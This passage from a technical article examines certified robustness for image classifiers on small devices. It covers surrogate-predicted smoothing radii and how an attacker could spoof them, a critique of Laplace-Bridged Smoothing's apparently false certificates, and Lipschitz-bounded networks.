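2. The smoothed classifier still returns "cat" on the altered image, and at least 97% of noisy copies still vote for it.
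3. If the surrogate now returns "dog" with q_A = 0.99, the device reports "dog" with a radius of 0.94.

The true share of votes for "dog" is at most 0.03, so the surrogate's estimate is too high by at least 0.96, far more than the offset of 0.02. The attack needs no noisy passes and works on every phone with the same app. A change of length 0.25 is usually enough to fool a network trained only on clean images. A surrogate copied from a noise-trained classifier is probably harder to fool, but it learned the vote only at the training images, and its output can still change sharply between them.

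Accelerated Smoothing protects the label better, because step 3 of its procedure still runs 100 real noisy passes. An attacker can't make it return a class that the smoothed classifier wouldn't, except with probability α, but can still inflate the radius. On an image with p_A = 0.67, the 100 passes confirm the class about half the time, and a surrogate pushed towards an output of 1 then gives a radius of 1.91 when the true radius is 0.22.

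Nobody seems to have published a measured attack on a surrogate that predicts the vote. Park and colleagues name shifts in the input distribution as a limitation and recommend monitoring or recalibration, but they evaluate accuracy, radii near the threshold and computing requirements without an attacker. The closest measured attack, on ordinary sampling, is in *Breaking certified defenses* (2020). It describes large but inconspicuous changes that made a smoothed classifier mislabel an ImageNet photograph and certify the wrong label with a radius of 0.24, compared with 0.13 for the original photograph. This is consistent with the theorem because the change was larger than the original radius. With a surrogate, an attacker could get a false certificate even with a change smaller than that radius.

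### Attempts to repair the calibration

One possible fix is to calibrate on attacked images. Qian and Xing found that the strength of the attack used in calibration predictably affects the share of correct outputs, and that one well-chosen attack can keep this share near its target over a range of attack strengths. But an offset fitted to one attack gives no guarantee against a better one, and it may become too large to be useful. *The Pitfalls and Promise of Conformal Inference Under Adversarial Attacks* (2024) tested methods that return a set of possible classes, and under strong attack they stayed correct only by returning nearly all the classes. The equivalent for RRISE would be an offset above 0.5.

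Smoothing the calibration itself gives a real guarantee. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) adds noise to the calibration images and to the deployed image, so the device needs one noisy pass. The same inequality that limits how fast a vote can change then limits how fast the failure rate can rise. If the average failure rate on unaltered images is p, it is at most

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + r/σ)

when an attacker changes every image by up to a length r. To keep the failure rate below 5% in the running example, the developer has to calibrate to 1.6% for r = 0.25, 0.4% for r = 0.5 and 0.013% for r = 1.0. The last of these takes about 7,500 calibration images. The result is still an average over natural images, so it doesn't cover an attacker who also chooses which photographs to start from.

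Related methods return sets of classes instead of radii. *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* (2025) uses one noisy pass, where earlier methods used about 100. *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks* (2025) uses networks whose output can change only by a fixed amount per unit of input change. This limits how far an ordinary calibration can degrade, for attacks of every size at once.

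### Uses that survive an attack

Systems should not rely on a surrogate's radius for any decision an attacker would want to influence. A door lock that accepts faces above some radius would accept an altered face with a spoofed radius, and a server that accepts high-radius readings would accept forged readings with spoofed radii.

The predicted radius is still useful when no attacker is choosing the inputs. A developer can track its average across a fleet of cameras, where a sudden drop may point to dirty lenses or a change in lighting. The radius can also serve as a rough safety margin against sensor noise or image compression if the calibration images come from the same cameras under similar conditions.

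The surrogate can also replace the pilot in a real vote, because the Clopper–Pearson bound is valid for any candidate class and any n chosen before the votes come in. On the Raspberry Pi with ShuffleNet, using one pass for a surrogate of similar size and the rest of the half second for the vote would raise the largest radius in the running example from 0.75 to 0.92. A surrogate with only its last layer retrained shares all its other layers with the base classifier, so storing both takes hardly any extra memory. For the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, the extra last layer has 5,130 weights, or about 5 KB at one byte each.

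The device can also abstain without sampling if the surrogate predicts a radius too close to the target for the betting rule to reach a decision within the cap, which saves the half second. An attacker who manipulates the surrogate's prediction can force an abstention or waste passes up to the cap, but can't obtain a false certificate this way, because the device issues certificates only after a real vote.

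## Certificates computed from a single pass of the model

A surrogate learns to predict the vote from examples. Two other methods calculate a radius from the network itself, with no noisy passes or second network. Laplace-Bridged Smoothing (Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses a formula to estimate how noise would affect an ordinary network's output. It is fast on small boards, but most of its published certificates appear to be false. Lipschitz-bounded networks limit how much the output can change when the input changes. Their certificates are sound if the limit is computed correctly, but the networks are large.

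### How Laplace-Bridged Smoothing works

Lin and colleagues want to certify networks that nobody trained on noisy images. They split the network into a feature extractor φ, which contains every layer but the last, and a last layer W, which turns the features into one score per class, called a logit. The device then does the following:

1. Run the network once to get the features φ(x) and the logits Wφ(x).
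2. Compute the Jacobian J, a table of how fast each feature changes with each input value.
3. Assume that the features respond to noise in a straight line, φ(x + ε) ≈ φ(x) + Jε. The noisy logits then follow a Gaussian distribution centred on the clean logits, with a spread that depends on J, W and σ.
4. Widen the spread to allow for uncertainty about the last layer's weights, which the developer estimates from the training data beforehand.
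5. Convert the Gaussian into a Dirichlet distribution, which produces random lists of probabilities that add up to 1.
6. Draw 100,000 lists and count how often the top class has the largest probability.
7. Compute the Clopper–Pearson bound from that count and return the usual radius σΦ⁻¹(bound), or abstain if the bound is at most one half.

Step 5 uses a formula called the Laplace bridge. For K classes whose logits have means μ_k and variances v_k, the Dirichlet parameters are

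a_k = (1/v_k) × (1 − 2/K + (e^(μ_k)/K²) × Σ_l e^(−μ_l))

The top class is the one with the largest a_k. A draw in step 6 needs only one random number per class, whereas a noisy pass requires running the whole network.

### Speed on the two boards

The table gives the times that Lin and colleagues measured for CIFAR-10 and the speed-up over 100,000 noisy passes. The last column, calculated from the earlier timings, shows how many noisy passes the same board could run in that time.

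| Board and network | Time per image | Speed-up | Noisy passes in the same time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jetson, ResNet-110 | 2.8 s | 33× | about 3,050 |
| Jetson, SqueezeNet | 1.2 s | 28× | about 3,600 |
| Raspberry Pi, SqueezeNet | 1.4 s | 494× | about 200 |
| Raspberry Pi, ShuffleNet | 0.9 s | 267× | about 370 |

On the Jetson, the saving is smaller than it looks. In 2.8 seconds, the board could run 100 pilot passes and 2,950 more, enough to certify a radius of up to 1.41 in the running example (σ = 0.5, α = 0.001). The Pi could certify at most about 0.75 with SqueezeNet in 1.4 seconds, so a sound one-pass method would help far more on the Pi. If the Pi's baseline came from 10,000 passes, which its timings don't rule out, the last two figures fall to about 20 and 37. On a server, the speed-up was 14 times for CIFAR-10 and 11 times for ImageNet.

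### Backward passes on a phone

Computing the Jacobian in step 2 requires backward passes, which training also uses to find gradients. One backward pass takes about as long as a forward pass and gives the gradient of one output with respect to every input value. ResNet-110 has 64 features, so the full Jacobian takes 64 backward passes.

SqueezeNet normally has 512 features. At 6.9 milliseconds each, 512 backward passes would take about 3.5 seconds on the Pi, which is more than the 1.4 seconds measured for the whole method. The program therefore probably takes a shortcut, such as differentiating only the ten logits, which needs ten backward passes but leaves out part of the weight uncertainty in step 4.

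Both boards ran the full version of PyTorch, which computes gradients. Phone apps usually ship compiled models, and the TensorFlow Lite format described earlier doesn't support gradients. Runtimes that allow training on the phone can compute them, but an NPU running a model compiled for forward passes usually can't. A developer could compile the backward pass as a second network, but the device would have to keep intermediate results that a forward pass discards. ResNet-110 produces about a million of them per image. Stored as 32-bit numbers, they would fill the STM32N6 microcontroller's 4.2 MB of built-in memory. Custom code could store only whether each value was positive, which takes about 130 KB.

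The method is also harder to use with an 8-bit network, because rounding turns the output into a step function whose true gradient is zero almost everywhere. The device would need gradients from a 32-bit copy of the network. It could instead estimate the spread of the logits by running the network on several noisy copies of the input, but the method is meant to avoid such sampling.

### Two results for one classifier

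Lin and colleagues' CIFAR-10 table contains a test of the method's validity. It gives certified accuracy at σ = 0.5 for ResNet-110 networks, with 100,000 samples per image.

| Training | How the radius was computed | Radius 0 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without noise | Noisy passes | 8.4% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| Without noise | Laplace-Bridged Smoothing | 85.4% | 81.1% | 75.2% |
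| With noise | Noisy passes | 63.4% | 41.4% | 21.8% |

An image counts at radius 0 if the method estimates that more than half of its noisy copies get the correct label. With 100,000 passes, sampling counts nearly every image for which this share is above about 51%. So the network trained without noise labels most noisy copies correctly on only about 8% of images. Laplace-Bridged Smoothing estimates this figure at 85%.

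The two results can't both be true of the same smoothed classifier, because the share of noisy copies that get a label depends only on the network and the noise. Sampling measures that share directly. Unless the two experiments used very different networks, the method's certificates are therefore false for about 77% of the test images, or nine in ten of those it certified with the correct label, although its stated failure probability is one in a thousand. The 8.4% is also about what a network would score if it put nearly every noisy image in the same class, which is plausible for a network trained without noise.

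The certificates don't protect the label the device returns either. The class with the largest a_k is normally the one the ordinary network picks for the clean image, and small changes to the image can easily change an ordinary network's pick. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) plots the scores of an ordinary ResNet-56 around one CIFAR-10 image. The margin, the gap between the highest score and the next, falls from 10.2 to zero within a distance of about 0.07. On a similar network, Laplace-Bridged Smoothing certifies a radius of 1.0 for three quarters of the images.

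### Where the errors enter

The Clopper–Pearson bound in step 7 accounts only for sampling error in the draws from the Dirichlet distribution. Drawing more lists brings the bound closer to the Dirichlet's probability for the top class, but it does not correct any difference between that probability and p_A.

The straight-line assumption in step 3 is one source of error. Lin and colleagues state it for small noise, but in the running example a typical noise vector has length σ√3072 ≈ 27.7, half the distance from an all-black image to an all-white one. The slope at the clean image gives little information about how the network behaves that far away. The assumption also keeps the average logits at their clean values, so it can't represent a network whose predictions shift to the wrong class on noisy images.

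The conversion to a Dirichlet distribution probably inflates the radii more. If a two-class network were linear, with margin M and slope s, its p_A would be Φ(M/(σs)) and its certified radius would be M/s, the exact distance to the decision boundary. For the ResNet-56 image, M/s is 0.07.

Suppose instead that there are ten classes, and nine have logits tied at 10.2 below the top one. The measured slope of the margin is about 146 per unit of distance, so the margin has a standard deviation of about 73 at σ = 0.5. If the logits are independent and have equal variance, that variance is about 2,650.

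| Calculation | Share of the top class | Radius |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian logits, as in step 3 | 13% | none |
| Dirichlet distribution, as in step 5 | 99.8% | about 1.4 |

The Dirichlet parameters are 0.91 for the top class and 0.0003 for each rival. The variance divides all of them equally, so it cancels out of their ratios, and the top class would still win about 99.7% of the draws even if the noise grew without limit. The result depends almost entirely on the clean logits, which are usually far apart in a network trained on clean images.

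This would also explain an odd result in the paper's appendix. Noise-augmented training raises the certified accuracy measured by sampling from 8.4% to 63.4%, but slightly lowers the certified accuracy computed by the method. Lin and colleagues attribute the drop to noise training bringing the classes closer together, which makes their approximation less accurate. But a method that tracked p_A should have shown a large gain.

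### The case for the approximation

Lin and colleagues support the conversion with a theorem that bounds how much the Dirichlet distribution differs from the distribution of probabilities implied by the Gaussian logits, as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. The bound is proportional to the size of the logits' covariance and holds when that covariance is small, a condition they call standard in analyses of this type. They argue that the approximation is accurate when the last layer's weights are well determined or the output probabilities barely respond to the logits, and that these cases dominate certification.

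That is a fair defence of the Laplace bridge in Bayesian neural networks, which treat their weights as uncertain. Researchers have recently used the bridge in these networks to estimate how uncertain a prediction is. The defence could also hold for very weak noise, but with 100,000 samples the certified radius can't exceed about 3.8σ, so σ = 0.01 would give a radius of at most 0.04. With a variance of 2,650 per logit, the condition is far from met.

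The theorem also leaves gaps when the variance is small. It starts from Gaussian logits, so it doesn't cover the error from the straight-line assumption. The constant in the limit is unknown in practice, and the algorithm doesn't lower its estimate of p_A to allow for the divergence. The proof also chooses Dirichlet parameters to match a target mean and covariance, while the algorithm computes different parameters.

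### A check on 300 images

A developer can test this method, or any other that predicts p_A, by running the real vote on a few hundred images:

1. Run the method on 300 test images and record each label with its lower limit on p_A.
2. Run 1,000 noisy passes per image through the same network at the same σ, and count the votes for that label.
3. Compute the Clopper–Pearson upper limit on p_A at a failure probability of 0.001.
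4. Mark the certificate as false if this upper limit is below the method's lower limit.

If the method is valid, the two failure probabilities together allow an average of 0.6 false marks, but the published table suggests about 230. The check takes 300,000 passes, which ResNet-110 can run in less than five minutes on the Jetson. Running the full 100,000 passes per image would also reveal much smaller errors, and would take about 49 minutes on an A100 graphics card.

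### A radius from the margin

A Lipschitz-bounded network gives a radius without approximating a vote. A function F has Lipschitz constant L if its output never moves more than L times as far as its input:

‖F(x + δ) − F(x)‖ ≤ L‖δ‖

Let F(x) be the list of logits and M the margin between the top class and its closest rival. To change the label, an attacker has to close the gap between the top class and some rival. That gap is the top logit minus the rival's, so it can change by at most √2 times the distance the whole list moves, which is at most √2 × L‖δ‖. The label therefore can't change while √2 × L‖δ‖ is less than M, and the certified radius is

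R = M/(√2 × L)

With a Lipschitz constant L = 1, a margin of 1 gives a certified radius of 0.71. The device runs the network once, subtracts two numbers and divides. This method uses no noise, so the certificate has no failure probability and an attacker gains nothing by predicting a random number generator. The certificate also applies to the network the device runs, rather than to a surrogate.

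Brau and colleagues point out that randomized smoothing works the same way, because the 1/σ limit described earlier is a Lipschitz constant. Smoothing needs thousands of passes to obtain its constant, whereas a Lipschitz-bounded network has one built into its weights.

Ordinary networks also have a Lipschitz constant, and the easy way to bound it is to multiply the constants of all the layers. If each of 20 layers can double a distance, the bound is about a million, and a margin of 10 certifies a radius of only 0.000007. Designers therefore build every layer with a constant of at most 1, usually from orthogonal matrices, which preserve length. They also train the network to produce large margins, because even with a small constant, a small margin certifies only a small radius.

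### Certified accuracy at the same radii

*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) introduces a network made of orthogonal matrices and simple shifts of the image features. It compares this network with earlier designs, including BRONet, from *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2025). The table gives certified accuracy on CIFAR-10. The smoothing row comes from Lin and colleagues' noise-trained ResNet-110 at σ = 0.5, with values between their published radii linearly interpolated.

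| Classifier | Weights | Passes | Radius 0 | Radius 0.14 | Radius 0.28 | Radius 0.42 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet (2024) | 83 million | 1 | 81.0% | 69.8% | 56.3% | 42.9% |
| BRONet (2025) | 68 million | 1 | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
| LipNeXt (2026) | 64 million | 1 | 81.5% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
| LipNeXt, extra training images | 512 million | 1 | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |
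| Smoothed ResNet-110 | 1.7 million | 100,000 | 63.4% | about 57% | about 50% | about 45% |

The Lipschitz-bounded networks do much better than smoothing at small radii, but they lose their lead by a radius of about 0.42 unless they train on extra images from a generative model. A smoothed classifier at σ = 0.25 would narrow the gap at small radii. Better training also helps smoothing at larger radii. In 2019, Salman and colleagues certified 58% of images at a radius of 0.5, more than the largest LipNeXt certifies at 0.42. The Lipschitz results on CIFAR-10 stop at 0.42, while smoothing can certify some images beyond 1.0.

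Smoothing certifies a larger share of ImageNet images than single-pass methods do. At a radius of 1.0, a LipNeXt with two billion weights certifies 22.4% of images, while Lin and colleagues' smoothed ViT-B/16, which has about 86 million weights, certifies 34.6% at σ = 0.5. At a radius of 0.14, LipNeXt certifies 41.2% and the smoothed ViT about 55%.

Hu and colleagues object that even a 0.1% false-certificate rate makes smoothing unsuitable where security is critical, and that lowering the rate takes many more passes. The second claim is overstated, since a far smaller α only doubles the passes, as calculated earlier. Their point that smoothing needs thousands of passes per image is much stronger, especially on a small device.

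### Fitting one on a device

Nobody seems to have published timings of a Lipschitz-bounded network on a phone or microcontroller, but the design of the smaller LipNeXt allows an estimate. Each of its 32 blocks multiplies by two 1,024 × 1,024 matrices at every position of a feature grid, so the blocks together perform about 67 million multiply-accumulate operations per position.

| Feature grid | Operations per image | Equivalent ResNet-110 passes | Time at the Jetson's ResNet-110 speed |
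|---|---|---|---|
| 8 × 8 | 4.3 billion | 17 | 15 ms |
| 16 × 16 | 17 billion | 67 | 62 ms |

With 67 passes, ten of them used as a pilot, smoothing certifies a radius of at most 0.60 in the running example. With 17 passes and the same pilot, it can't produce a certificate. So if the target radius is small, certifying with a Lipschitz-bounded network probably takes less computation on a device like the Jetson.

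Memory is the larger obstacle. At one byte per weight, the smaller LipNeXt takes 64 MB, compared with 1.7 MB for ResNet-110. A phone can hold that, but the STM32N6 has only 4.2 MB. The smallest CIFAR-10 network in Hu and colleagues' comparison, LOT-20 from 2022, would take 18 MB, and its certified accuracy is 36.3% at a radius of 0.42. Accuracy falls fairly slowly as networks are narrowed, though. On 400 ImageNet classes, cutting LipNeXt's width from 4,096 to 1,024 reduced its weights about 16-fold and lowered certified accuracy at a radius of 1.0 from 30.0% to 22.9%.

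Inference time also depends on the type of layer. Some designs compute their constrained weights once, and inference then takes no longer than in an ordinary network of the same size. Skew-orthogonal convolutions apply several convolutions in place of one every time the network runs. BRONet and LOT use Fourier transforms in each layer and calculate with complex numbers, which NPUs rarely support. LipNeXt uses only matrix multiplications, shifts and absolute values, so it should suit an NPU best.

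A developer can't simply convert an existing model. Standard attention layers, the core of transformers, have no finite Lipschitz constant, and Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks. Rounding the weights to 8 bits also means the matrices are no longer exactly orthogonal. If rounding let each of LipNeXt's 64 matrices stretch distances by 1%, L could rise to 1.89 and the radius would fall by almost half. The device also rounds intermediate results, so the developer has to subtract the largest possible effect of that rounding from the margin.

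### When the bound is wrong

Some common ways of computing L underestimate it, which makes the certified radius too large. The power method, which estimates a matrix's largest stretch by repeated multiplication, approaches the true value from below, so stopping early gives too small an L. Brau and colleagues recommend methods that approach the true value from above, such as Gram iteration.

Some layers can also violate the constraint they are designed to meet. Lai and colleagues warn that skew-orthogonal convolutions truncate an infinite series, which can leave a layer with a Lipschitz constant above 1. They also found that the iterative method in LOT can lose orthogonality during training, even in 64-bit arithmetic. LipNeXt also approximates its updates, and corrects the accumulated error once per epoch. Developers should therefore compute an upper limit on L from the exact weights they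 ship.

Software bugs can do more damage. Brau and colleagues describe a flawed reference implementation of GloRo, a Lipschitz method. In one demonstration, it certified 98.42% of handwritten-digit test images at a radius of 1.58, although an attack found adversarial examples within that distance.

*A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) presents a program whose correctness a computer has checked. It computes the Lipschitz bounds once, then certifies each output using exact fractions instead of floating-point numbers. On a 2021 MacBook Pro, certification took about 8 milliseconds per output, including reading and printing text, regardless of network size. A phone could probably run this step for every image, but the program doesn't account for rounding errors inside the network, so those need a separate allowance.
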